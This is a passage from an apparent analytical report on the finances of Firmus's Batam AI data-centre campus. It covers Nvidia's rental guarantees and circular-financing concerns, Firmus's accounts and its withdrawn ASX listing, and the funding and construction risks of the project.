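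The length of the commitments also suggests that they come from Nvidia's guarantee, which usually lasts exactly six years. Start-ups and inference providers are the least likely customers to sign for that long, and Nishball and colleagues think that renting out the chips on a six-year contract would go against the spirit of Nvidia's programme.

Firmus's phrase "customer commitments" suggests the opposite, as does Nishball and colleagues' description of the whole sum as customer revenue. But those customers could include Nvidia, which had already agreed to be a Firmus customer through DGX Cloud.

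Public evidence does not settle whether the US$25 billion estimate relies on Nvidia's promise, but it probably does for at least the later years, when few start-ups would have made commitments. To that extent, the figure depends more on Nvidia's ability to pay than on demand from start-ups. That could satisfy lenders, but it should not satisfy a buyer of Firmus shares, because income at the floor price would leave almost nothing for shareholders.

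### Is Nvidia financing demand for its own chips?

Critics worry that Nvidia is creating some of the demand it reports. When a supplier helps its customers pay, its sales rise immediately, but it takes on the risk that the customers cannot pay later. If Nvidia guarantees a loan that a neocloud spends on Nvidia chips, Nvidia's sales look stronger than they would if the neocloud had to borrow on its own credit.

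The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* calls Nvidia "something of a central bank" for companies that expand the market for its chips. According to the article's tally of Nvidia's filings up to the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia has made up to US$164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments and more than US$7 billion in direct investments. The guarantees include promises to pay landlords if tenants default, according to Dina's *Huang* (The Next Web, 2026).

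The headline slightly overstates the risk from neoclouds, because Dina says the total also covers other large customers. Nvidia's commitments under the programme that includes Firmus are much smaller, at US$36 billion in August 2026 according to Tom's Hardware. If that figure includes Batam at something like Sharon AI's floor, the campus accounts for more than half of it.

Nvidia's later accounts show even larger commitments, mostly to its suppliers. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at US$540 billion in the October quarter. Supply commitments made up US$390 billion of that, secwatch.observer reports, which leaves about US$150 billion in other commitments. According to Jon Peddie Research, when supply commitments more than doubled in the previous quarter, Kress said Nvidia was mainly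 buying memory. Nvidia also risks being left with parts it cannot use if demand for its chips falls.

Another possible sign of easier credit is that Nvidia is waiting longer for payment. In *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) calculates that the average wait rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter, after barely changing for two years. The money customers owed Nvidia grew by 64 per cent, while its sales grew by 18 per cent. Tunguz expects Nvidia to give more credit as it sells more to companies with weaker finances than the hyperscalers. Kress attributed the change to longer payment terms for certain investment-grade customers, which would mean it has little to do with neoclouds like Firmus.

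The Bank of England shares some of the critics' concern. In its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank worried that financial links within the industry make stress in one part more likely to spread to others. The Batam deal has such links. Nvidia is Firmus's supplier, shareholder and guarantor, and Coatue has invested in both Firmus and its landlord. The deal is also opaque, because nobody outside it knows the floor price.

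Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CNBC in October 2026 that demand for neoclouds was "off the charts", Dina reports. He had earlier said that neoclouds had trouble raising capital despite the demand, according to EconoTimes. Kress rejects the idea that Nvidia is a lender. She said in August that "independent capital still underwrites every deal on its own merits".

Nishball and colleagues defend the comparison with a central bank, which lends when other lenders will not and stops when they return. In their view, Nvidia is giving banks time to learn how the rental market works, after which neoclouds will be able to borrow without a guarantee. They also note that AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, has offered similar guarantees since 2025. AMD agreed to rent back unsold capacity from neoclouds and use it to develop its own software.

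Huang's reply is strong but incomplete. High rents are hard to explain without real demand for the chips, and some customers are paying for a year in advance. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* says the high prices suggest that AI laboratories are still short of accelerators, and approves of how Nvidia has disclosed its guarantees. But a customer's money can also come from Nvidia. Dina reports that Nvidia owns about US$99 billion of shares in companies that buy its chips, and Parekh lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its holdings.

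Kress's reply is weaker, because a bank that checks whether the loan could be repaid at Nvidia's floor price is judging Nvidia's credit much more than the project's merits. Nishball and colleagues write that lenders start from a normal hyperscaler loan and replace the hyperscaler's credit rating with Nvidia's. They add that the best lenders also examine the neocloud's customers and prices, partly with SemiAnalysis's help. A lender has less reason to examine these when Nvidia has promised to pay.

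To bring in more outside money, Nvidia has announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone and other financial firms that aim to raise more than US$500 billion for AI infrastructure over time, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*. It has also talked to insurers about loans backed by its chips. Outside money would reduce the circularity only if the investors accepted the risk of falling rents themselves. If they required a guarantee from Nvidia, its exposure would grow with the lending.

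### What would happen if rents fell

The table shows how a fall in rents would affect Batam. It applies Sharon AI's floor of US$2.33 and a 40 per cent share, with 170,000 GPUs fully rented for six years. In the last row, Nvidia rents the capacity at the floor price and sublets it at the market price.

| Average market rent | Customers pay | Nvidia's gain or loss | Firmus receives |
|---|---|---|---|
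| US$4.00 | US$35.7 billion | Gains US$6.0 billion | US$29.8 billion |
| US$3.00 | US$26.8 billion | Gains US$2.4 billion | US$24.4 billion |
| US$2.33 | US$20.8 billion | None | US$20.8 billion |
| US$1.50 | US$13.4 billion | Loses US$7.4 billion | US$20.8 billion |

The lenders do well in every row because they based the size of the loan on the floor. A fall from US$4.00 to US$3.00 would cost Firmus 18 per cent of its income and Nvidia 60 per cent of its share. Below US$2.33, Nvidia would bear any further fall in full.

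Nvidia could easily afford this at one campus. A loss of US$7.4 billion over six years is about US$1.2 billion a year, and Technopolis News gives Nvidia's profit for the October 2026 quarter as US$64.9 billion. Even the full US$164.5 billion of guarantees and commitments equals about two and a half quarters of profit at that rate. Nvidia would not have to pay it all at once, and for part of it would get computing power that it could use to develop its own AI models.

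Nvidia's profit would probably fall at the same time as the rents, which weakens this comparison. How much profit fell would depend on why the rents did.

In effect, Nvidia is insuring Firmus against a fall in rents on old chips caused by Nvidia's own better ones. Chips could improve quickly, given CoreWeave's tenfold gain with Vera Rubin on one model. If rents fell for this reason, Nvidia would lose money on some guarantees but have little to fear, because customers would still be buying its new chips. The critics' objection therefore has little force in this case.

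If rents fell because AI companies ran short of money, the critics would be right. Start-ups would stop renting, neoclouds would stop ordering chips, and Nvidia would have to pay out on its guarantees at many sites at once. Nvidia's support would also have made the fall worse by adding chips to the market that lenders would not otherwise have financed. Huang's evidence of strong demand is little reassurance, because demand that depends on venture capital can disappear within a year or two, while the guarantees last six years.

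Investors began to worry about neoclouds before there was any clear sign of falling rents. Parekh reports that in one week of October 2026, shares in three large neoclouds, CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, fell by 15 to 20 per cent, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15 per cent. Borrowing without help would then have cost a company like Firmus far more than in July, which made Nvidia's guarantee more valuable. But the guarantee only reassures lenders. Firmus still needed shareholders to provide the rest of the money for Batam, and by late October Nvidia itself was discussing a larger stake.

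## The accounts and the withdrawn stock market listing, July to October 2026

Nvidia's guarantee helps Firmus borrow, but shareholders still have to provide part of the money for the chips. Firmus raised money for this in a private share sale in August 2026. It then planned a public sale more than twice as large for October, but withdrew it on 9 October, two weeks before its shares were due to start trading.

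### The August round

In early August Firmus sold US$2 billion of new shares at a valuation of more than US$10.5 billion, according to Dina's *Nvidia-backed Firmus raises $2bn more, doubling its value to over $10.5bn* (2026). Coatue and Nvidia bought again. The trading firm Jane Street and a fund run by Blackstone invested for the first time. Blackstone had already led Firmus's US$10 billion debt facility.

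The valuation was roughly double April's US$5.5 billion, but it included the US$2 billion of new cash. Without that cash, investors valued the business at about US$8.5 billion, 55 per cent more than in April. Firmus also said it had raised more than US$3 billion by selling shares over the past year. This time its total matches its announced rounds, which come to about US$3.1 billion from September 2025 to August 2026.

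Firmus planned to spend the money on Project Southgate in Australia and on expansion across Asia-Pacific. Curtis said it would help with "the early steps" of the Indonesian project, according to techpartner.news' *Firmus raises $2.8b for AI factory expansion*. *Meta強化亞太AI基礎建設 東南亞資料中心搶租Firmus算力* (方, 2026) reported that Firmus also announced in August that it would buy the Benmax business that makes its HyperCube modules.

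### Contracts with OpenAI and Meta

In the second week of September, OpenAI signed a multi-year contract for computing capacity at two Malaysian sites. Dina's *Firmus seeks $5bn in its ASX float at a $10.5bn value* (2026) describes OpenAI as the anchor customer, the large tenant whose contract makes a site easier to finance. Neither company disclosed the contract's value.

The size of the Malaysian project is also unclear. Sean counts about 865 MW of new projects in Tasmania, Batam and Kuala Lumpur. Subtracting 360 MW for Batam and 84 MW for the St Leonards site in Tasmania leaves at most 421 MW for Malaysia. But *Firmus IPO (ASX: AIF) Locks In Shares At A$11* (2026), an article on the Australian investment website The Bull, gives a total of 430 MW for Firmus's three Tasmanian sites, which would leave only about 75 MW.

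Meta followed on 29 September with agreements for capacity at Firmus's sites in South-East Asia, according to Reuters' *Meta taps Australia's Firmus for AI computing capacity in Southeast Asia* (2026). Firmus did not name the sites, and 方 mentions both Batam and Malaysia without saying which will serve Meta.

If Meta is going to Batam, the campus has a customer that lenders already trust, and Firmus depends less on Nvidia's guarantee there. There is some reason to think Meta is going there. The OpenAI contract had already taken Firmus past 900 MW of contracted capacity, and Sean puts everything Firmus runs or plans at 911 MW. Meta must therefore have taken either new capacity or capacity Firmus had already counted, and Batam is the largest block that had no named customer. However, Curtis said in August that the Indonesian campus would serve AI-native companies. "Contracted" could also refer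 to Firmus's agreements with landlords, in which case the 900 MW figure is weak evidence about customers.

### Revenue, losses and the order for Batam

Firmus's financial year ends on 30 June, so its 2026 accounts close one day after it announced the Batam campus. According to Sean, the audited accounts show:

- revenue of US$50.8 million
- a loss of US$68.2 million
- a commitment to buy US$8.3 billion of chips for Batam
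- up to US$550 million of prepayments on those chips, due by December 2026

These figures are second-hand, but other evidence supports some of them. Sean also cites an ABC report that Firmus earned just US$1,327 in Australia during the year, which fits Epoch AI's estimate that the Melbourne hall began operating only in August. Nearly all the revenue must therefore have come from abroad, where Firmus ran about 4 MW in Singapore. At Melbourne's 2.2 kW per accelerator, 4 MW would supply about 16 million GPU-hours a year, so revenue of US$50.8 million would mean a plausible rental price of about US$3.20 per GPU-hour. If Singapore uses older chips, which draw less power, it may have more of them, each earning less.

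The loss also fits the forecast Firmus gave investors in October, reported in The Bull's *Firmus IPO Officially Shelved* (2026), of a further loss of about A$77 million (US$54 million) for the six months to December 2026. Firmus therefore expected to lose money faster than in the previous year, even with Melbourne starting to earn rent.

The chip commitment is about 160 times the year's revenue, but its size is plausible for a 360 MW campus. The prepayments are harder to check. They total US$550 million, which is less than 7 per cent of the order and about eleven times the year's revenue. The August round would cover them more than three times over, provided Firmus had not spent the money elsewhere.

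Paying for the rest of the order is the larger problem. If lenders finance 70 to 80 per cent of the US$8.3 billion, Firmus has to find US$1.7 billion to US$2.5 billion itself. That could use up the whole August round and leave nothing for projects in Tasmania or Malaysia.

### How many chips US$8.3 billion buys

US$8.3 billion spread over all 170,000 accelerators is about US$49,000 each. Firmus seems to have paid much more per accelerator in Melbourne. The Australian Financial Review's Chanticleer column put that shipment of 18,400 accelerators at A$2 billion, or about US$1.4 billion, which is roughly US$76,500 each. The table shows how many accelerators the commitment would buy at different prices.

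| Price per accelerator | Where the price comes from | Accelerators bought | Share of 170,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US$49,000 | US$8.3 billion divided by 170,000 | 170,000 | 100 per cent |
| US$73,000 | US$8.3 billion divided by the 114,000 GPUs that fit in 360 MW at full power | 114,000 | 67 per cent |
| US$76,500 | Reported cost of the Melbourne shipment | 108,000 | 64 per cent |
| US$100,000 | An assumed higher price for Vera Rubin | 83,000 | 49 per cent |

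The first row is unlikely because Firmus would be paying about a third less than in Melbourne for a campus that will probably contain mostly newer and more powerful chips. Firmus could get close to that average only if the 170,000 chips included many CPUs, which cost far less than GPUs.

The US$8.3 billion commitment more likely covers half to two-thirds of the 170,000 GPUs, or about 83,000 to 108,000. The 170,000 figure was always a maximum, and the commitment may cover only what Firmus has firmly ordered. At maximum power, that many Vera Rubin GPUs would draw about 260 to 340 MW at the 360 MW site, so Firmus might have room for few more unless Nvidia's power management works as well as projected.

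### US$19.4 billion or US$72.8 billion of contracts

Two very different totals have been reported for the money customers have promised Firmus. Sean cites the directors' letter in the annual accounts, which gives US$19.4 billion for future contracts with big technology companies. The offer document for the October share sale reportedly gave US$72.8 billion.

The smaller total cannot include Batam's expected revenue, because Firmus put that revenue at US$25 billion or more. It also covers only big technology companies, whereas Firmus intended Batam mainly for start-ups. It probably includes the Melbourne contract that Bloomberg reported in March.

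The larger total almost certainly includes Batam. Spread over Sean's 911 MW, US$72.8 billion is about US$80 million per megawatt, which is within Batam's range of US$69 million to US$83 million (US$25 billion to US$30 billion for 360 MW). Firmus therefore seems to have valued nearly all its capacity at about the same rate. If the total excluded Batam, the other 551 MW would have to earn US$132 million per megawatt.

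The two totals can then fit together as follows:

| Part of the total | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contracts with big technology companies, from the directors' letter | US$19.4 billion |
| Batam, from Firmus's June estimate | US$25 billion to US$30 billion |
| Remainder | US$23.4 billion to US$28.4 billion |
| Total in the offer document | US$72.8 billion |

OpenAI and Meta signed contracts in September, after the financial year ended. Those contracts could account for the remainder, but only if the directors left them out of their letter. If the directors wrote the letter late enough to include OpenAI's contract, most of the remainder would have to come from Meta or from customers Firmus has not named.

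Information Age gives a third figure, A$20 billion of combined contract revenue once all the sites are running in 2028. This is probably an annual figure rather than another version of the US$19.4 billion. Firmus forecast earnings before interest and tax (EBIT) of US$5.75 billion for its 2028 financial year, which it could not earn from contracts worth US$20 billion in total over five years. Five years of revenue at A$20 billion (about US$14.1 billion) a year would also come close to the US$72.8 billion.

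On these figures, Batam would provide roughly a third of Firmus's revenue in 2028. The offer document apparently treated the Batam revenue as contracted. If some of that revenue is Nvidia's guarantee, part of the US$72.8 billion is money promised by Firmus's own supplier.

### What the campus would cost

Firmus has published no cost for Batam. The nearest comparison is Oracle's site at Nongsa, which DayOne also built and which Epoch AI estimates at US$2.7 billion for 72 MW:

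US$2.7 billion ÷ 72 MW = US$37.5 million per MW

US$37.5 million × 360 MW = US$13.5 billion

This method is imprecise because Epoch AI's figure is itself an estimate and Oracle's chips are probably a generation older than Firmus's. Newer chips cost more each but draw more power, so the cost per megawatt could be higher or lower. Firmus might get a discount for a larger order, or pay more because memory has become scarce. If the 360 MW included cooling, the computers would use about 288 MW and the estimate would fall to US$10.8 billion.

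Other starting points give similar answers:

| Basis | Cost per MW | Cost of 360 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Batam chip commitment, plus buildings at the cost of NeutraDC-Nxera's Kabil site | US$34 million | US$12.2 billion |
| Oracle's site at Nongsa | US$37.5 million | US$13.5 billion |
| Firmus's Melbourne site | US$39 million | US$14.0 billion |
| Firmus's five new projects, at A$51 billion | US$41 million | US$14.9 billion |
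| Firmus's five new projects, at US$51 billion | US$59 million | US$21.2 billion |

The first row uses US$8.3 billion as the cost of all the computing equipment, so its figure is too low if Firmus has ordered only part of what it needs. The last two rows differ because Information Age gives the cost of the five projects as US$51 billion in one place and $51 billion in another, and an unmarked dollar sign in an Australian publication normally means Australian dollars.

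The $51 billion cost seems more likely to be in Australian dollars. Firmus planned to borrow around US$30 billion to build its data centres, according to *Hero to zero* (2026), a report by Australia's national news agency, AAP. Adding the US$5 billion share sale gives US$35 billion, which is close to A$51 billion (about US$36 billion). If the cost were US$51 billion, Firmus would have had to find another US$16 billion.

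A cost of US$12 billion to US$15 billion for Batam is therefore reasonable. If DayOne's buildings cost as much per megawatt as NeutraDC-Nxera's site, they would account for about US$3.9 billion of that, which Firmus would probably repay through its rent over many years.

### The A$7.1 billion offer

In April Firmus was planning to raise US$2 billion on the stock market. By mid-September it wanted up to US$5 billion, Dina reported. It then set the price at A$11 a share for a base offer of A$7.1 billion, with trading due to begin on 23 October. A greenshoe, an option to sell extra shares if demand was strong, could have taken the total to US$5.5 billion.

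At A$11 a share, Firmus would have been worth A$43.7 billion (about US$31 billion), making it one of Australia's 20 largest listed companies. The Bull expected the main share indices to add Firmus quickly. Funds that track those indices would then have had to buy the shares, and that prospect gave other investors a reason to buy first.

The A$43.7 billion includes the money Firmus hoped to raise. Without it, the price valued the existing business at about A$36.6 billion (US$26 billion), nearly two and a half times the August valuation. Assuming the same number of shares, the August investors had paid about A$4.50 a share. Between the two valuations, Firmus had signed OpenAI and Meta but built very little more.

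The price also depended on the forecast of US$5.75 billion in EBIT for Firmus's 2028 financial year, which ends in June 2028. The forecast assumes that all the planned sites are running, but Firmus's June announcement allows chips to keep arriving at Batam until the end of 2028. Either the forecast assumes a faster timetable at Batam, or it shows what Firmus would earn in a year once all the sites were finished.

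The Bull calculated that the offer valued Firmus, including debt, at roughly 13 times this forecast. It seems to have divided a value in Australian dollars by earnings in US dollars. In a single currency the multiple is about 9, or nearly 11 if the debt is US$30 billion, AAP's figure, rather than The Bull's A$30 billion. All these multiples use a forecast that was more than a hundred times Firmus's latest annual revenue.

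### How much of the offer was for Batam

The Bull reported after the withdrawal that Firmus had meant to spend the proceeds mainly on GPUs for Batam. Four days before that report, it had said the main use was an expansion covering five new sites. Information Age put the planned spending from the offer on servers and deployment in Tasmania and South-East Asia together at about A$4.4 billion (US$3.1 billion). That is 62 per cent of the offer and the most that could have gone to chips for Batam.

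If The Bull's later account is right, Batam accounted for at least US$2.5 billion of the server money, leaving US$600 million or less for Tasmania and Malaysia. That seems low, because Firmus also has large projects in both places. Dividing the money in proportion to planned capacity would give Batam 42 per cent, or US$1.3 billion. The true figure for Batam is probably between US$1.3 billion and US$2.5 billion.

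An allocation of about US$2 billion would fit the order in the accounts, since Firmus needs US$1.7 billion to US$2.5 billion on top of its loans to pay for US$8.3 billion of chips. By withdrawing the offer, Firmus lost roughly the money it needed to complete that purchase.

### From excess demand to withdrawal

The offer seemed to be going well on Monday 5 October, when The Bull reported that indicative bids had passed A$7.1 billion and that Firmus had moved the deadline for orders forward by a day, to Thursday. Indicative bids are not binding, and roughly half of the new shares were reportedly set aside for existing shareholders, so the early total may have given little idea of what new investors would pay.

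On Tuesday Greg Boorer of CDC revealed that CDC's partnership with Firmus to build 1.6 gigawatts of data centre capacity around Australia had ended. Boorer said the two sides were "misaligned". Curtis told Startup Daily that they had "mutually agreed earlier this year" to stop. The partnership was less than a year old when they agreed to stop.

According to both accounts, the partnership ended before the offer began. Many investors may still have been surprised, because Dina was describing the 1.6-gigawatt plan as Firmus's flagship as late as 14 September. The offer itself showed signs of the change. The Bull's article of 5 October put Project Southgate at 430 MW, all in Tasmania, about a quarter of the earlier target.

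The end of the partnership has little direct effect on Batam, where DayOne is the landlord, and CDC still houses Firmus's chips in Melbourne. But without the 1.6 gigawatts in Australia, Batam makes up about 40 per cent of the capacity Firmus runs or plans, so a delay there would do more damage to the company.

By Wednesday night the managers of the sale were considering cutting the price to A$9, and on Thursday newspapers reported a price of around A$8.25. Shares in Maas Group, which owns 3.2 per cent of Firmus and supplies it with equipment, fell by 22 per cent that day and almost 7 per cent more on Friday. Firmus announced on Friday morning that it was withdrawing the offer and would seek private funding instead.

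### Why the sale failed

Firmus blamed "recent market volatility" for the withdrawal. Its board said the terms available "would not appropriately reflect the strength of the company's business". The statement implies that Firmus could have sold its shares but thought the price too low. Rob Talevski, chief executive of the broker Webull Australia, told AAP, "Clearly, demand's not there."

Shares in other neoclouds also fell sharply during October, but market volatility is a weak explanation for a sale that went from excess demand to withdrawal in four days. Even at A$8.25 a share, the existing business would have been worth about US$19 billion, more than 80 per cent above its August valuation. The board therefore turned down a price that would still have given its shareholders a gain, though a smaller one.

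To raise the same A$7.1 billion at the lower price of A$8.25 a share, Firmus would have had to issue about 860 million new shares instead of 645 million, and existing shareholders would have kept 79 per cent of the company instead of 84. That is a small reduction in ownership in return for the cash to buy the Batam chips, if buyers really were willing to pay A$8.25. The board's refusal makes more sense if they were not, or if the board was confident of finding private money on better terms.

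Investors had several objections of their own, which The Bull and AAP set out:

- **Little of the capacity existed.** Firmus was running only about 5 per cent of the capacity it had sold, compared with roughly 25 per cent at NextDC, an established Australian data centre operator. A young company will always look worse on this measure, but Firmus was asking investors to pay for sites it had not built.
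- **Existing shareholders could sell at once.** Up to 58 per cent of the existing shares would have been free to trade on the first day. At A$11 those were worth about A$21 billion, three times the offer, and August's investors had a large profit to take.
- **Existing shareholders were getting many of the new shares.** The Bull wrote that this left new investors paying mainly to let the old ones cash out. That is not quite right, because money paid for new shares goes to Firmus whoever buys them. But fewer outside buyers had tested the price than the size of the offer suggested.
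- **Firmus was still making losses.** The forecast loss of A$77 million was only about 1 per cent of the offer, so it mattered less than doubts about whether Firmus could finish its sites on time.

The news about CDC strengthened those doubts, because Firmus had just lost the partner that built its only large site. Talevski also pointed to a growing public backlash against data centres, which Firmus had already faced in Tasmania.

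The main problem was probably price, since investors would have accepted each of these risks more easily at half the valuation. Morgan Stanley, one of the four banks leading the sale, had encouraged high expectations by suggesting that Firmus could be worth US$65 billion to US$90 billion, two to three times its value at A$11 a share. Investors had good reason to discount that estimate, because banks that manage a share sale usually earn more when it raises more.

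Talevski thought Firmus could still list later at a lower valuation because investors forget quickly. According to Sean, some investors were entitled to bonus shares if Firmus had not listed by 30 November, which would leave everyone else with a smaller percentage of the company.

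## Funding and construction, October to December 2026

When Firmus withdrew its listing on 9 October, it lost up to US$5 billion of planned funding as payments for the Batam chips were coming due. The possible replacements were a private round from existing investors and a further investment by Nvidia. By early December there was no sign that either had closed.

### The private round

On the day Firmus withdrew its IPO, TMTPost's Chinese news report *据称Firmus在搁置IPO计划后寻求融资至多30亿美元* said that Firmus and its advisers were negotiating with existing investors to raise US$2 billion to US$3 billion, possibly through a combination of shares and debt. The report did not say whether Nvidia would take part.

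The existing investors had already planned to buy about half of the withdrawn offer, or US$2.5 billion. Firmus was therefore asking them for roughly the same amount and giving up the half it had hoped to raise from outsiders. TMTPost suggests that their earlier plans could speed up the round. But they had good reason to ask for a price below A$11, because private shares are much harder to sell than the soon-to-be-listed shares they had planned to buy in October.

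The table shows how much of the company US$2.5 billion would buy at three earlier prices, if the whole sum went into new shares.

| Basis for the price | Value of the existing business | Share of Firmus that US$2.5 billion buys |
|---|---|---|
| The offer price of A$11 a share | US$26 billion | 9 per cent |
| The reported lower price of A$8.25 | US$19 billion | 12 per cent |
| The August valuation | US$10.5 billion | 19 per cent |

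Large investors such as Coatue would be helping to set the price they themselves paid. A low price would cost them little, and shareholders who could not join the round would lose the most.

Debt would avoid that problem but would be expensive. If Firmus borrowed US$1 billion at the 15 per cent that CoreWeave's bonds yielded in October, it would pay US$150 million a year in interest, about three times its revenue in its last financial year. Debt would also do less to reassure the banks, which expect shareholders to pay part of the cost of the chips.

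Sean described Firmus as still seeking private money on 15 November, so the round had not closed in its first five weeks. That is not long for a deal of this size, but Firmus had a payment deadline in December.

### Nvidia's talks

Later in October, The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Back GPU Cloud Provider Firmus After Investors Balk* reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Firmus. It is not clear whether this money would be part of the US$2 billion to US$3 billion round or in addition to it. If Nvidia put US$500 million into the round, it would supply between a sixth and a quarter of the total.

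Nvidia has a strong reason to invest, because banks will not lend against the Batam chips until shareholders have paid their part, and Firmus cannot complete its US$8.3 billion order without the loans. An investment of US$500 million would help protect that order.

An investment by Nvidia would be weaker evidence of confidence in Firmus than the same sum from an outside investor, because Firmus could spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips.

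### The prepayments and the bonus shares

Prepayments of up to US$550 million for the Batam chips were due by December. It is not known whether Firmus paid, deferred or renegotiated them.

Firmus could probably pay with the proceeds of its August share sale, unless it had already spent them on other projects. Nvidia could also have agreed to wait for payment, since it is a shareholder in Firmus and would gain little by pushing the company into difficulty. Paying later might delay delivery, because other Nvidia customers want the same chips.

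Separately, some investors became entitled to bonus shares because Firmus had not listed by 30 November. It is also unknown whether Firmus has issued the shares, how many there are, or which investors are entitled to them.

The investors who paid US$2 billion in August, at a valuation of US$10.5 billion, hold about 19 per cent of Firmus. If, for example, they held the right and received one extra share for every ten they owned, everyone else's combined stake would fall from 81 to about 79 per cent, and Firmus would receive no cash in return. Investors with the right could also agree in the private round to give up their bonus shares in exchange for a lower price on new ones.

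### Who would lend for Batam

Firmus already has a US$10 billion debt facility, but it seems to be for Australia. *Latham Represents Coatue in Connection With Blackstone and Coatue’s US$10 Billion Debt* (2026), a notice from Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised Coatue, says the money will fund the next phase of Project Southgate, which it describes as AI infrastructure across Australia.

Southgate has since shrunk from 1,600 MW to 430 MW, but that probably leaves little of the loan available for Batam. At the Melbourne site's cost of about US$39 million per megawatt, 430 MW would still cost nearly US$17 billion. The lenders would also have to agree to any transfer, and they designed the loan around contracts with hyperscalers and other strong customers.

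The Batam project therefore probably needs its own loan, of US$5.8 billion to US$6.6 billion if lenders finance the usual share of the chip order. It is unclear whether Firmus has signed one. The failed listing made a loan harder to get, because a lender would first ask where the rest of the money was coming from.

### Construction and the first quarter of 2027

DayOne is building the campus, according to BTW Media. Quartz (2026) attributes the target of the first quarter of 2027 to Firmus. That target dates from the June announcement, and neither company is known to have confirmed or changed it since the listing failed.

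The state of the site's permits and grid connection is not publicly known, nor is whether the first chips have arrived. No satellite analysis like Epoch AI's work on the Oracle site has established how far construction has progressed. Batam Pos reported in early November that two of ten data centres were finished and eight were still under construction. The Firmus campus may be one of the eight.

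Earlier projects give some idea of what is possible:

- **DayOne's buildings.** The third building at Nongsa took about ten months to go from a half-built shell to operation. To open at Kabil by the end of March 2027 at that pace, DayOne would have needed a half-built shell by the end of May 2026, a month before Firmus announced the campus. DayOne had signed its power contract in April, so it could have started early.
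- **Firmus's chips.** In Melbourne, Firmus needed at least ten months from ordering its chips to running them. Ten months from the end of June 2026 is the end of April 2027. If Nvidia waited for the December prepayments before it scheduled deliveries, the same interval would end in October 2027.

Both comparisons point to the second quarter of 2027 or later, but Firmus could still meet its target in a limited sense by installing a single HyperCube in a finished part of the site and saying that the campus was open. A HyperCube of 32 racks holds 2,304 GPUs, little more than 1 per cent of the planned maximum.

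A small opening would also suit the island's electricity supply, because the grid had only about 150 MW to spare in October.

Water could delay the later phases more than the first. The authorities told developers in September to desalinate seawater for cooling, and Batam Pos reported on 2 November that work on a desalination plant for data centres would start soon. That plant is unlikely to be ready by March, so the first halls would need a cooling system that uses little water or a temporary supply from the island's reservoirs.

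A partial opening in the first half of 2027 is therefore plausible if Firmus raises the money, but a large cluster running by the end of March is implausible. Two of Firmus's seven sites were running when Dina counted them in September, and the company would be trying to build several of the other five at the same time as Batam.

### DayOne's share of the work

Firmus cannot install any chips until DayOne delivers the data halls, so DayOne's ability to pay for construction matters as much as its record as a builder. DayOne's current finances and any plans for a stock market listing are not established.

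The buildings at Kabil would probably cost about US$3.9 billion. DayOne and its partner borrowed about US$410 million for the 72 MW at Nongsa, or US$5.7 million per megawatt. Borrowing the same amount per megawatt for Kabil would raise a little over US$2 billion, leaving DayOne and any partners to find the other US$1.9 billion.

DayOne may not be able to borrow for Kabil at the same rate as for Nongsa, where the banks were lending against a lease to Oracle, a large and established company. Firmus, the tenant at Kabil, is far smaller and still making losses, so the banks could reasonably ask for a higher interest rate, a larger deposit from Firmus or a rent guarantee from Nvidia.

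DayOne has an advantage over Firmus because it holds the contract for 450 MW of electricity on an island where power is becoming scarce, and it could offer the halls to another tenant. Cheng (2026), in *Firmus Technologies withdraws ASX IPO as investors question AI infrastructure risk*, noted that other companies in Asia-Pacific were still speeding up their AI construction when Firmus withdrew its IPO. A hyperscaler looking for capacity near Singapore would be an obvious replacement.

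DayOne could also build in stages, finishing each hall only when Firmus had the money to fill it. That would protect DayOne from empty buildings but would slow the project even if Firmus found its funding a few months later.

### If Firmus could not pay

No known public document describes what would happen to the Batam campus if Firmus ran out of money. The outcome would depend mostly on how far the project had progressed, but also on Firmus's contracts with Nvidia, DayOne and any lenders. The table gives the most likely outcomes under the usual terms for this kind of deal.

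| When Firmus stops paying | The chips | The halls | Nvidia's credit support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chips arrive | Nvidia sells them to another customer, and Firmus may lose its prepayments | DayOne looks for another tenant or slows construction | Probably never starts, because there is no working capacity to rent |
| After the chips arrive but before they run | Lenders can take them and sell them, or pay another company to install them | DayOne has finished halls with no rent coming in | Probably has not started |
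| After the campus opens | Lenders can take them over and keep them running | DayOne keeps its rent if the new operator stays | Could continue if the new operator supplies the same capacity |

Lenders are most exposed at the stage shown in the middle row, when they have paid for the chips but cannot yet rely on Nvidia to rent them. If 18,400 chips, the number in Melbourne, sat idle for a month, they would lose value and fail to earn about US$31 million at the price Nvidia guaranteed Sharon AI.

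Before providing any money, a lender would want DayOne to agree to let the chips stay in the hall if Firmus failed, and Nvidia to agree to honour its guarantee to whoever took over. Moving tens of thousands of liquid-cooled GPUs to another site would take months and would probably cost more than paying DayOne's rent. It is not known whether the Batam contracts include these terms.

How much the lenders recovered would depend on why Firmus had failed. If it failed only because it could not raise money from shareholders, other buyers would probably still want the chips and Batam's electricity, and another operator could open the campus. If it failed because demand for AI computing had fallen, the chips would be worth far less, and Nvidia's guarantee would be the lenders' main protection. Shareholders would probably lose most or all of their money in either case.

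### The US$16.5 billion plan for Batam

In December, the local news article *Investasi Data Center Rp275 T Bidik Batam* (Sultan, 2026) reported that global investors were preparing a much larger sum, up to US$16.5 billion, for data centres on Batam. It names only Blackstone, which led Firmus's debt facility, and describes the others only as international partners.

The parties reportedly signed a memorandum of understanding in Bali on 3 December. Such memorandums rarely commit anyone to spending money. Danantara, an Indonesian sovereign wealth fund, is involved, but BP Batam seems to have been left out. Ariastuty Sirait, BP Batam's deputy for public services, told Batam Pos on 6 December that the agency had received no official information from Danantara or the investment ministry.

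The US$16.5 billion plan could cover the Firmus campus, which would probably cost US$12 billion to US$15 billion. At the Oracle site's cost of US$37.5 million per megawatt, including chips, the plan would pay for about 440 MW of IT power. Blackstone also knows Firmus well, since one of its funds bought shares in the company in August, and Firmus needed money when the plan was made.

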